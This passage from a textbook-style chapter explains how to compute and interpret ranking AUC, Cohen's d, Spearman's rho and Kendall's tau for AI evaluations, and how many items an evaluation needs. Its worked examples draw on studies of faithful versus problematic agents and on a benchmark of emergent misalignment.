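Robertson reports a ranking AUC of 0.983 for the dense PubMed data and 0.967 for the sparse data. The 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents form 60 pairs, each worth 1/60, or 0.017. Robertson gives only the decimals, but 0.983 is 59/60 and 0.967 is 58/60, so dense and sparse scoring differ by one pair.

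The counts almost determine the rankings too. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) studies how much an AUC reveals about hidden labels. In one of its examples, a contestant submits four guesses, learns that their AUC is 0.75, and can deduce all four labels. Swapping two neighbours with different labels changes the number of misordered pairs by exactly one. So if there are no ties, an AUC of 59/60 is possible only if the lowest faithful agent sits just below the highest problematic one and every other pair is in the right order. An AUC of 58/60 means that either one faithful agent sits below two problematic agents or two faithful agents sit below one problematic agent.

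Going from the dense data to the sparse data thus reduced separation on PubMed very little, but AUC on this pool is too coarse to measure a small loss. It is also too coarse for Robertson's comparison of seven ways to estimate the full table from a third of it. The seven methods' AUCs take only three values, 0.950, 0.967 and 0.983, which correspond to 57, 58 and 59 correctly ranked pairs. Two methods based on standard item response models got 59, one more than the method Robertson recommends. The typical error in predicting held-out scores ranged from 0.121 for the recommended method to 0.196 for the worst, yet both had an AUC of 0.967. Ranking AUC on this pool is therefore not useful for choosing among the seven.

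The comparison also leaves it unclear which scores Robertson averaged. The appendix describes each agent's average as a mean over its evaluated items. If all seven methods started from the same sparse scores, they would all give the same means and the same AUCs, so the averages probably come from the filled-in tables. When a score is modeled as ability minus difficulty, averaging each agent's filled-in row over all items ranks the agents by estimated ability, apart from small effects where scores reach their limits.

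The AUCs of the other two domains are harder to convert into pairs. The earlier taxonomy has 6 faithful and 9 problematic translation agents, which make 54 pairs, and 4 faithful and 13 problematic peer-review agents, which make 52. The published translation AUC of 0.938 falls between 50.5/54 (0.935) and 51/54 (0.944), and the peer-review AUC of 0.646 falls between 33.5/52 (0.644) and 34/52 (0.654), so neither matches a whole or half number of pairs. Both would fit 48 pairs, as 45/48 and 31/48. Each domain would have 48 pairs with one fewer problematic agent (6 × 8 and 4 × 12), but other group sizes also fit, and an average over several random draws need not correspond to a whole number of pairs. The agents behind these two figures may therefore not be exactly those in the taxonomy. A published AUC should come with the size of both groups so that readers can quickly run this check.

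### The leverage of a single model

The sixty pairs come from only 19 agents, and each faithful agent appears in 15 of the pairs. When an agent's score changes, all of its pairs can change together. Hanley and McNeil point out that such comparisons are not independent, so sixty pairs carry less information than sixty separate trials would.

If one of *f* faithful models ranks last, it loses all *n* of its pairs and the AUC cannot exceed 1 − 1/*f*. If one of *n* problematic models ranks first, the ceiling is 1 − 1/*n*:

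| Faithful models | Problematic models | Highest AUC if one faithful model ranks last | Highest AUC if one problematic model ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the PubMed pool, one misranked faithful agent could turn a nearly perfect AUC into a mediocre one, while a misranked problematic agent would lower it about a quarter as much. Each model in the smaller group affects the AUC more, and in pools built from prompts the faithful group is often the smaller one.

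For the news summaries, the AUC could depend heavily on whether the human-written reference summaries count as faithful. Robertson and Koyejo scored these references but left them out of their list of faithful summarisers. The references had an average TVD-MI score of 0.636, higher than the agents that altered facts, did minimal work or hinted at conspiracies. A language-model judge that could see the article put the references below all three, with a win rate of 0.234 compared with 0.324, 0.355 and 0.703. If the references were added as a fifth faithful model, they would be in a fifth of all the pairs. They would win at least three of their pairs under TVD-MI and lose at least three under the judge.

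It is debatable whether those losses would count against the judge. The references averaged 43 words and the standard faithful agent's summaries averaged 106, so the judge may have been rewarding completeness. Every loss lowers the AUC equally, and only examining the model responsible can show whether the score, the label or the model is at fault.

### Item-level AUC

Robertson and Koyejo published AUCs for the same three domains before Robertson's later study, and they are much lower. The table sets them beside the later ranking AUCs and the values of Cohen's *d*, all for TVD-MI:

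| Domain | Ranking AUC (sparse data) | Item-level AUC | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.967 | 0.753 | 6.53 |
| OPUS | 0.938 | 0.703 | 3.08 |
| ICLR | 0.646 | 0.544 | 1.82 |

The two AUC columns differ because they measure different things. The later study reused the earlier responses and critic judgements, so the gap does not reflect an improvement in the method. Robertson and Koyejo computed an AUC for each item, without averaging each agent's scores first. On each item, they called a pair of agents positive if both were faithful, and negative if one was faithful and the other problematic. The item's AUC is the share of comparisons between a positive and a negative pair in which the positive pair has the higher TVD-MI score, with ties counting half. They averaged these AUCs over all items.

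Pooling the scores of all items into one AUC would give a different result, as with mixed tasks and model sizes, because it would also compare summaries of different articles. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* makes the same distinction for classifiers with several classes, where averaging the AUCs within classes leaves out the comparisons between classes that a pooled AUC includes.

An item-level AUC of 0.753 measures how well the agreement between two responses to one item indicates that both come from faithful agents. Item-level scores are noisy because a single item provides only a few critic judgements per pair of agents. Averaging over many items removes much of that noise, which is probably the main reason the ranking AUCs are higher.

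But a good item-level AUC does not guarantee a good ranking AUC. Suppose a pool has 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents. Two faithful agents always score 0.8 with each other, a faithful and a problematic agent score 0.3, and two problematic agents score 0.9, perhaps because they all make the same omissions. The item-level AUC is 1, since 0.8 is higher than 0.3. But a faithful agent's average over the other 18 agents is (3 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.3)/18 = 0.38, while a problematic agent's is (4 × 0.3 + 14 × 0.9)/18 = 0.77. Every problematic agent therefore ranks above every faithful one, and the ranking AUC is 0. The item-level AUC doesn't reflect this because its calculation leaves out the scores of problematic agents with each other.

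*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) counts correctly ordered pairs in another way. It tests seven metrics meant to detect whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, which is a different sense of "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava edited a language model's stored facts to make two versions, for example one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both versions should answer "no" when asked if Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. Their statistic, diagnosticity, is the share of explanation pairs in which the metric scores the faithful explanation higher.

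Diagnosticity compares only the two explanations for the same question, whereas ranking AUC compares every faithful model with every problematic one. Zaman and Srivastava also give no credit for ties when computing diagnosticity, so a metric that gives every explanation the same score gets 0, while its AUC would be 0.5. This may partly explain why metrics with continuous scores did better in their tests than metrics with yes-or-no scores, which tie often. All seven metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

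### Why Cohen's *d* can be large when models overlap

The ranking AUC for peer reviews is only 0.646, although Cohen's *d* in the same domain is 1.82, which would suggest strong separation. Robertson and Koyejo had registered a *d* of 0.5, a medium effect, as the threshold to exceed.

The two can differ this much because Robertson and Koyejo compute *d* from category averages. They use a paired version, and the pairing has to be by item because the categories contain different numbers of agents. For each item, one takes the difference between the average score of all good-faith agents and that of all problematic agents. Dividing the mean of these differences by their standard deviation across items gives *d*. The denominator therefore reflects variation between items, while averaging each category removes the differences between its agents.

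An invented example with three agents in each category shows the consequence:

| Category | Per-model averages | Category average |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | 0.90, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Problematic | 0.62, 0.58, 0.10 | 0.43 |

One excellent agent and one terrible agent produce the whole difference of 0.20 between the categories. The other two good-faith agents both score below the other two problematic ones, so the good-faith agent scores higher in only 5 of the 9 pairs, an AUC of 0.56. Suppose there are three items, on which the categories differ by 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.03, so *d* is 0.20/0.03, or about 6.7. This is slightly higher than the published PubMed value, even though the ranking is barely better than chance.

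A rough conversion shows how far apart the two statistics are in the peer-review data. If *d* measured the gap relative to the spread among individual models, and the models' averages in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the AUC would be Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Under these assumptions, a *d* of 1.82 would correspond to an AUC of 0.90, and the reported AUC of 0.646 would correspond to a *d* of about 0.53.

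Part of the discrepancy may come from the style agents, which count towards *d* but not towards the PubMed ranking AUC. If all agents have equal weight, the style agents account for 71% to 75% of the good-faith average, depending on the domain.

The choice of statistic can change which scoring method looks better. On PubMed, the language-model judge with access to the source text had a larger *d* than TVD-MI (8.14 against 6.53) but a lower item-level AUC (0.717 against 0.753). The judge's AUC was lower even though Robertson and Koyejo had first averaged its verdicts on each response over many comparisons, which they did not do for TVD-MI. They did not compute a ranking AUC for either method, so these figures don't show which would better separate the individual agents.

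## Computing Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, and choosing what to correlate with

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare the ranking of models by evaluation score with a second ranking of the same models, called the reference ranking. Both statistics are 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Both are easy to compute, but what the result means depends on where the reference ranking came from.

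### One pair of rankings, worked both ways

Suppose an evaluator ranks five invented models and then ranks them again using new items:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the old items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on the new items | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference *d* | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *d*² | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spearman's rho, which dates from 1904, is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. For *k* models without ties, it simplifies to

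ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*k*(*k*² − 1)).

Here Σ*d*² is 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's tau, from 1938, counts pairs. Five models form ten pairs. B ranks above C and D on the old items but below both on the new ones, so those two pairs are discordant, and the other eight are concordant. With *P* concordant and *Q* discordant pairs,

τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2) = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, write tau as 1 minus twice the share of discordant pairs, which gives the same result, 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The share of pairs that the two rankings order alike is therefore (1 + τ)/2, which is 0.8 here.

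Rho can't be interpreted as simply because it squares the distance each model moves. If A and B had swapped places, and C and D had too, there would still be two discordant pairs and tau would still be 0.60, but Σ*d*² would be 4 and rho would be 0.80. Rho falls more when one model moves two places than when two pairs of neighbours swap.

Tau is usually lower than rho, so a threshold that suits one will be too strict or too lenient for the other. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, note that for unrelated rankings of many models, rho is about 1.5 times tau. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of shortened benchmarks, looks for the number of items needed for a correlation to reach 0.90 and 0.95, but lowers these targets to 0.80 and 0.90 for tau.

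### Ties

Now suppose C and D tie on the new items. They share ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5, just as tied models do when computing ranking AUC. With ties, the simplified formula for rho is no longer exact. It gives 0.675, while the ordinary correlation of the two rows of ranks gives the correct value, 0.667.

For tau, the pair C–D is now neither concordant nor discordant, which leaves *P* = 7 and *Q* = 2. Researchers divide the difference of 5 by different things:

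| Statistic | Divide *P* − *Q* by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tau (also tau-a) | all 10 pairs | 0.50 |
| Tau-b | √(10 × 9), from the untied pairs in each ranking | 0.53 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | the 9 pairs untied in both rankings | 0.56 |

Many statistical packages compute tau-b. The version of tau hardly matters with one tie, but it matters a lot with many. Pohle and colleagues point out that when there are ties, tau and rho may be unable to reach 1 however closely the two rankings are related. Tau-b reduces this problem and gamma removes it, but gamma ignores tied pairs completely. If a score puts one model of ten on top and ties the other nine, gamma can be 1 based on only nine of the 45 pairs.

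### How much one swap changes the result

The smallest possible disagreement between two untied rankings is a swap of two neighbours. It makes Σ*d*² equal to 2 and creates one discordant pair. A much larger disagreement occurs when the top model falls to the bottom and all the others move up one place. The formulas give these values:

| Models | Rho, one swap | Tau, one swap | Rho, top model falls to bottom | Tau, top model falls to bottom |
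|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.667 | −0.200 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.976 | 0.929 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.600 | 0.714 |
| 30 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.806 | 0.867 |

With 30 models, rho can be above 0.8 even if one ranking puts the other's best model last. With eight models and no ties, the highest rho below 1 is 0.976.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses its EMERGE benchmark to rank eight models by how much their general behaviour worsens after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. A response counts as misaligned if judges score its behaviour below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. To see whether these cut-offs mattered, the researchers tried 15 combinations and correlated each resulting ranking with the original. The lowest rho was 0.976, which they identify as a single swap of adjacent models. All the swaps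 were among four models with similar scores.

Another check by Domingues and colleagues gave a rho of 0.905 and a tau of 0.786. With eight models, these correspond to a Σ*d*² of 8 and three discordant pairs out of 28. They report that only three neighbouring models changed places, so the order of those three must have reversed completely, with Qwen3-8B falling from third to fifth. Only the two Gemma models have overlapping confidence intervals, although the paper calls all three models statistically tied. The check used a reduced set of items covering five of the eight behaviours, which may be why Qwen3-8B moved.

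Robertson's comparison of dense and sparse scoring gave a tau of 0.890 for the 30 PubMed agents. They form 435 pairs, so about 0.055 × 435 = 24 pairs are discordant. The published confidence interval of 0.833 to 0.933 corresponds to 15 to 36 discordant pairs. The rho of 0.972 implies a Σ*d*² of about 126, or 4.2 per agent, so a typical agent moved about two places. Robertson describes the rankings as nearly perfectly preserved, which is reasonable if the reader only needs an agent's approximate rank, but less so when choosing between agents with adjacent ranks.

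### The same score on less data or other data

Robertson's reference ranking comes from the dense data, so the rho of 0.972 is evidence that the ranking is repeatable. A method can produce a repeatable ranking even if its estimates are inaccurate. Of the seven methods Robertson compared, the one with the largest error in predicting held-out scores had the highest rho, 0.983.

The two rankings are also not independent. Robertson drew the sparse scores from the same 80% of the table that makes up the dense data, so about two fifths of the dense scores are the sparse scores. If an agent's sparse scores were high by chance, they also raise its dense average.

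A simple case shows how large this part–whole inflation can be. Suppose that all models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Each model's full average uses *n* scores with variance σ², and its partial average uses *m* of the same scores. The partial average has variance σ²/*m* and the full average σ²/*n*. Their covariance is also σ²/*n*, because the partial average makes up a share *m*/*n* of the full one. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives an expected correlation of about

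√(*m*/*n*).

For a third of the table against four fifths, this gives √(33/80) = 0.64, and rho would be only slightly lower. A correlation above 0.6 could therefore arise without any real difference between the agents. Robertson's 0.972 is too high for overlap alone to explain, but the baseline for judging it is about 0.6 rather than 0.

Correlating a part with the whole that contains it inflates the correlation more when the part is nearly the whole. EMERGE averages its results over 13 training datasets. When Domingues and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, the resulting ranking always had a rho of at least 0.905 with the full one. But the two rankings share 12 of the 13 datasets, and √(12/13) is 0.96, so values this high would be common even if the datasets were unrelated. They also ranked the models separately on each dataset and correlated these rankings in pairs, which is much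 more informative because the paired rankings share no test results for the trained models. The mean rho was 0.80, and the lowest was 0.33.

Whether the overlap is a flaw depends on the purpose. It helps someone who only wants to reproduce the ranking on a fixed set of items by scoring some of them, because the scored items are part of the total. Someone who wants to know how the models would rank on new items needs a reference that shares no items with the sample. Yauney and colleagues built one by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing a small set of questions from one half, and comparing the ranking on those questions with the ranking on the other half. When they chose questions from a whole benchmark, they found almost no loss of reliability on the unseen half. This fits the formula, which gives an inflation of only √(100/6,000) = 0.13 for 100 questions out of about 6,000. When they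 chose questions separately for each subtask, where the chosen questions form a larger share, reliability was slightly worse on the unseen half.

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the tau to expect between two independent benchmarks of equal size and uses it as the standard of comparison. Robertson's data would allow something similar, because the dense scores could be split into two separate sets, each covering about a third of the table. The resulting rho would probably be below 0.972, because the overlap would be gone and the reference ranking would be noisier.

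### Comparing with random subsets

Overlap is harder to avoid when researchers remove items from an existing benchmark and want to know if the remaining items still rank models the same way. As a baseline, they can draw many random subsets of the same size, correlate each subset's scores with the full benchmark's, and compare those correlations with the one for their own subset. The random subsets overlap with the full benchmark just as much, so the comparison accounts for the inflated correlation.

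In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the current version, models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. A simple classifier could often pick the correct answer without seeing the question, mainly because correct answers contain more negations. The researchers removed the questions that contributed most to this shortcut and kept the other 476.

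Across 14 models, the ranking on the 476 questions in the cleaned set had a rho of 0.915 with the ranking on all 790. Removing questions at random also lowers rho. For 50 random subsets of 476 questions, the mean rho was 0.961 with a standard deviation of 0.034, and 8% of the subsets had a rho below 0.915. The cleaned set's rho is therefore low but within the range that random removal produces. Its tau was 0.827, or about eight discordant pairs out of 91, while the random subsets averaged 0.910, or about four.

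Even a rho clearly below those of the random subsets would not have proved that cleaning had damaged the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues point out that some models may be better than others at exploiting negations. Removing that advantage should change the ranking, so matching the old ranking isn't the goal when correcting a benchmark.

Random subsets are a hard baseline to beat when choosing items to shorten a benchmark. According to *HoloCosm* (2026), this is because the average over a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the full average, and its error shrinks as the subset grows. Yauney and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks, an established selection method, with ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It had the same tau as random selection but did better on their own measure of which pairs of models it could tell apart. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) uses random selection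 as one of its baselines on 70 benchmarks.

However, one random draw isn't enough for the baseline. *HoloCosm* repeated the selection with ten random seeds on three benchmarks and found that individual subsets varied substantially even where the average was good. A researcher who compares a carefully chosen subset with a single unlucky draw will overestimate how much the careful selection helped.

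### Another judge

A score that depends on a language model judge may reflect that model's peculiarities. To test this, Robertson repeated the scoring of 100 PubMed items with Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4o-mini. The two rankings of the 30 agents had a rho of 0.872, which corresponds to a typical move of a little over four places. That is about twice as far as agents moved when Robertson discarded more than half of the dense scores. Some of the movement between the two judges' rankings may come from using fewer items rather than from changing the judge. The judges agreed less on which items were difficult, with a rho of 0.687.

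Robertson takes the judges' agreement on agents as a sign of real differences in quality rather than biases of one judge. The agreement does make a bias peculiar to GPT-4o-mini less likely as the main explanation. But a cross-judge correlation can't detect errors that both judges make. Both read the same responses, and they could share a bias, such as a tendency to recognise a common source more easily in long or detailed text.

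Averaging can also hide disagreement between judges. The two judges used for EMERGE, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, ranked the eight models in the same order, so rho was 1. When they classified single responses as misaligned or not, their Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These disagreements largely cancel when each model's score is an average over thousands of responses.

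Each judge's kappa with a human annotator was only about 0.60. The annotated sample deliberately included many difficult cases and had about 22 test responses per behaviour, so 0.60 and 0.80 are not directly comparable. Still, the perfect rank correlation between the judges does not measure how well either agrees with a person.

### Human ratings and real outcomes

Human ratings make a stronger reference when people can judge the property in question. Researchers still have to check whether the correlation ranks models or something else. Bloom's comparison with human raters, for example, ranked transcripts. People also make mistakes and disagree, so scores that correlated perfectly with one person's ratings would reproduce that person's errors.

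Outcomes can be better still if researchers can wait for them or find them in past records. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies. Rho was 0.92 between the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark and their ranking on real changes whose results are known. In 89% of the 66 pairs of models, the better forecaster of the real changes also scored higher on the benchmark. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowers rho to 0.73, so the result depends heavily on a few cases.

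The study also tried two rankings that require no new testing. Ranking the models by price identified the better forecaster in 67% of pairs, and a popular leaderboard based on users' votes did so in 60% of the pairs it covered. These are more useful baselines than the 50% expected from guessing, because expensive models tend to be better at many things, and a benchmark that ranked forecasters no better than price does would be of little use.

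Developers may want to predict how a larger model will turn out. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses existing small models trained on 25 different collections of text to check whether a benchmark ranks the collections in the same order as it does with billion-parameter models. It reports the share of pairs of collections that both model sizes put in the same order. This share, called decision accuracy, is tau on a different scale. Because the reference ranking comes from the same benchmark at a larger model size, the comparison shows whether small experiments predict large ones, but not whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

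### Another benchmark

Researchers often compare a new benchmark with an established one. *Benchmark^2* measures a benchmark's quality by its average tau with the other benchmarks in its field. It treats an average above 0.7 (fewer than 15% of pairs discordant) as high consistency and one below 0.4 (more than 30%) as low. A low average may mean that the benchmark is worse than the others or that it measures something they miss, and a high average may reflect a flaw they all share.

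Rankings can also disagree because benchmarks combine their results differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether coding agents can make software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares the eight submissions that appear on both. The official rankings have a rho of 0.452, with nine discordant pairs out of 28. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, which counts how often an agent reaches the level of a reference solution, raises rho to 0.762 and leaves six discordant pairs. But scoring the GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule lowers rho with the official SWE-fficiency ranking to 0.238, with 11 discordant pairs. Using a common rule therefore doesn't reliably make the two benchmarks agree.

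Domingues and colleagues kept the judges and cut-offs the same and changed the questions. They compared EMERGE with the eight questions that most earlier studies of this kind of misalignment had used. The two sets ranked the eight models similarly, with a rho of 0.88. But when the researchers ranked the 13 training datasets by how much misalignment each caused, the two sets put 21% of the pairs in opposite order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.58 if there are no ties. An evaluator choosing a model and one choosing training data would draw different conclusions about whether the old questions are good enough. (The older questions measure misalignment after training, while EMERGE measures the change from before, which may account for some of the difference.)

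### The faithful and problematic labels

An evaluator could also correlate the models' scores directly with their labels, coding faithful as 1 and problematic as 0. This correlation does measure separation, but its maximum is well below 1 because the labels tie all the models within each group, and a ranking without ties can't match them perfectly.

The maximum follows from the formulas. Take *f* faithful and *n* problematic models, *N* in total, with no ties between their scores. If every faithful model outranks every problematic one, the mean ranks of the two groups differ by *N*/2. The standard deviation of the ranks is √((*N*² − 1)/12), and that of the labels is √(*fn*)/*N*. Correlating ranks with labels then gives

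maximum ρ = √(3*fn*/(*N*² − 1)).

For tau-b, all *fn* faithful–problematic pairs are concordant, and the remaining pairs are tied in the labels. Dividing *fn* by √(*fn* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2) gives

maximum τ-b = √(2*fn*/(*N*(*N* − 1))).

With the 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents of the PubMed pool, these are √(180/360) = 0.707 and √(120/342) = 0.592. Plain tau has an even lower maximum of 120/342 = 0.351, which matches the bound that *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives for correlating a two-valued variable with a continuous one. The maximum depends on the size and balance of the pool:

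| Faithful models | Problematic models | Maximum rho | Maximum tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 0.520 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.707 | 0.592 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.850 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.867 | 0.725 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.866 | 0.711 |

In the PubMed pool, a rho of 0.66 with the labels means that 58 of 60 pairs are in the right order, though it would look low beside Robertson's 0.972. In a pool of ten faithful and ten problematic models, a higher rho of 0.70 would correspond to worse separation, with an AUC of only about 0.90.

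When no scores tie, rho and tau-b each equal their own maximum multiplied by (2 × AUC − 1). Gamma equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it can reach 1. Correlating scores with two-valued labels therefore adds no information beyond ranking AUC and the sizes of the two groups. Ranking AUC is easier to interpret because perfect separation gives 1 in every pool.

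## How many items are needed

Scoring models on more items makes their average scores more precise, so ranking AUC and rank correlation both tend to rise. Rank correlation between two independent rounds of scoring approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Ranking AUC usually levels off below 1 because true averages vary among models with the same label, and some faithful models may have lower true averages than some problematic ones.

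### The ceiling on ranking AUC

Suppose the true average scores of the faithful models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *w*, the within-group spread, and those of the problematic models follow the same distribution shifted down by a gap *g*. Each item adds independent noise with standard deviation *s* to a model's score. Averaging over *J* items divides the noise variance by *J*, so a model's observed average varies around its group's centre with variance *w*² + *s*²/*J*.

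Now draw one faithful and one problematic model at random. The difference between their observed averages has mean *g* and variance 2(*w*² + *s*²/*J*), because the variances of independent quantities add up. Ranking AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(*g* / √(2(*w*² + *s*²/*J*))),

where Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

This example uses an invented gap of 0.10, an invented within-group spread of 0.05, and noise of 0.31, the standard deviation that Robertson reports for TVD-MI scores. With 25 items, the formula gives an AUC of Φ(0.10/0.113) = Φ(0.89) ≈ 0.81. With 200 items, the AUC is 0.90. With unlimited items, the noise disappears and the AUC is Φ(*g*/(*w*√2)) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92. Going from 25 to 200 items therefore adds 0.09, and adding more items after that can add at most 0.02.

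An evaluator who wants a particular AUC can solve the formula for the number of items:

*J* = *s*² / (*g*²/(2*z*²) − *w*²), where Φ(*z*) is the target.

A target of 0.90 has *z* = 1.28 and requires 177 items in this example. For a target of 0.95, *z* is 1.645 and the denominator is negative, so no number of items is enough. More items reduce noise but not the overlap between the two groups' true averages. Reducing that overlap would take a score that puts the groups further apart or varies less within them.

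The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, the same amount of noise for every model, and items whose noise is independent. If the groups have different spreads, the sum of their two variances replaces 2*w*². Dependence between items can matter much more. If 200 questions come in sets of ten about the same document, and the errors within a set have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent questions. The formula gives an average over many possible pools, and the result from a single small pool can be well above or below it.

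### Which noise counts

A noise level of 0.31 is too high for an evaluation that gives every AI model the same items. The 0.31 is the standard deviation of all the scores in the table, so it includes the differences between easy and hard items. In Robertson's model, a score is ability minus difficulty, plus noise. If two AI models get the same items, the average difficulty lowers both of their average scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so *s* should include only the remaining noise.

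Robertson's results allow two rough estimates of it. After Robertson fitted abilities and difficulties to the dense data, the typical error in predicting held-out scores was 0.111 for PubMed, 0.123 for OPUS and 0.129 for ICLR. Robertson also took two agents and two items at a time and combined their four scores so that both ability and difficulty cancel. The median size of the result was 0.129 for PubMed, which would correspond to a noise level of about 0.10 per score if the noise followed a bell curve. With a value of 0.12, the invented example needs far fewer items:

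| Items | AUC if *s* = 0.31 | AUC if *s* = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Reaching the target of 0.90 now takes 27 items instead of 177. The ceiling is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on *s*.

The higher noise level is roughly right if each model gets its own random items and the evaluator compares raw averages, without Robertson's correction for difficulty.

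Adding items shrinks random differences in difficulty but not systematic ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six types of attack. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and one of the best faced mostly hard ones. The simulation covered two thirds of the product-attack pairs, with 500 trials each, but ranking the products by their averages gave a rho of only 0.809 with their true order. The result was the same in all 20 repetitions, so more trials would not have helped. A model that estimated difficulty recovered the order perfectly, but Kang generated the data from the same type of model, so real data would be a harder test.

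Noise also comes from the models themselves, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

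Across many evaluations, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in such paired comparisons. An evaluator who can't get more items can therefore gain a lot of precision by running the same ones again. Suppose prediction noise is twice as large as data noise, which makes its variance four times as large. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5 units with one answer per item and 1 + 4/5 = 1.8 units with five. Five answers per item then reduce the variance as much as having 2.8 times as many items. Having five times as many items would reduce it further, because repeated answers don't reduce data noise.

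### Reliability and expected rank correlation

A similar derivation works for rank correlation. Suppose an evaluator scores the same models twice, each time on *J* new items, and let *V* be the variance of all the models' true averages. The two observed averages of a model share its true average but have separate noise. Their covariance across models is therefore *V*, each has variance *V* + *s*²/*J*, and their correlation is

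*R* = *V* / (*V* + *s*²/*J*).

This is the reliability of the averages. For two models chosen at random, the difference between them in the first round and the difference in the second also have correlation *R*. If the averages follow a bell curve, the two differences have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(*R*)/π. Tau is twice this probability minus 1, so its expected value is

τ ≈ (2/π) arcsin *R*.

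A longer argument gives the corresponding result for rho in a large pool:

ρ ≈ (6/π) arcsin(*R*/2).

In the invented example with equal numbers of faithful and problematic models, *V* is the within-group variance plus a quarter of the squared gap, or 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. With the higher noise level of 0.31, the formulas give these approximate values:

| Items | Reliability | Expected tau | Expected rho | Ranking AUC |
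|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Tau rises more slowly than rho, because even small amounts of noise can swap models that are almost equally good.

*R* is computed without labels, so it depends on how much the models differ in total, not on whether those differences are related to faithfulness. If the gap in the example were 0 and the within-group spread were 0.071 instead of 0.05, *V* would still be 0.005 and the columns for reliability, tau and rho would be the same up to small approximation errors, but the AUC would be 0.5 in every row. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the measurement textbook, points out that no purely statistical procedure can establish that a benchmark measures what it claims to.

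We can use the two formulas together to estimate whether scoring more items would raise a low AUC. Robertson's peer-review agents had a ranking AUC of 0.646 with a third of the table scored, and Robertson writes that dense scoring would do no better. The published comparison across domains has no dense AUC for peer review, but the claim is plausible because the rank correlation (rho) between the sparse and dense rankings was 0.950. The overlap between the two data sets inflates that figure, so we cautiously assume that the reliability of the sparse scores is only 0.8. The noise variance is then a quarter of the variance between agents. If the labelled agents vary about as much as the whole pool, removing all of the noise would raise the AUC from 0.646 to only about 0.66.

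### The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

Expected tau and rho depend on how different the models are, so a short test may look good because the pool contains some very strong and some very weak models. To measure which comparisons a short test gets right, Yauney and colleagues grouped pairs of models by how much their accuracy differs on the full benchmark, in steps of half a percentage point. For each group, they computed how often the better model also scored higher on the short test. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest difference at which this happens at least 80% of the time.

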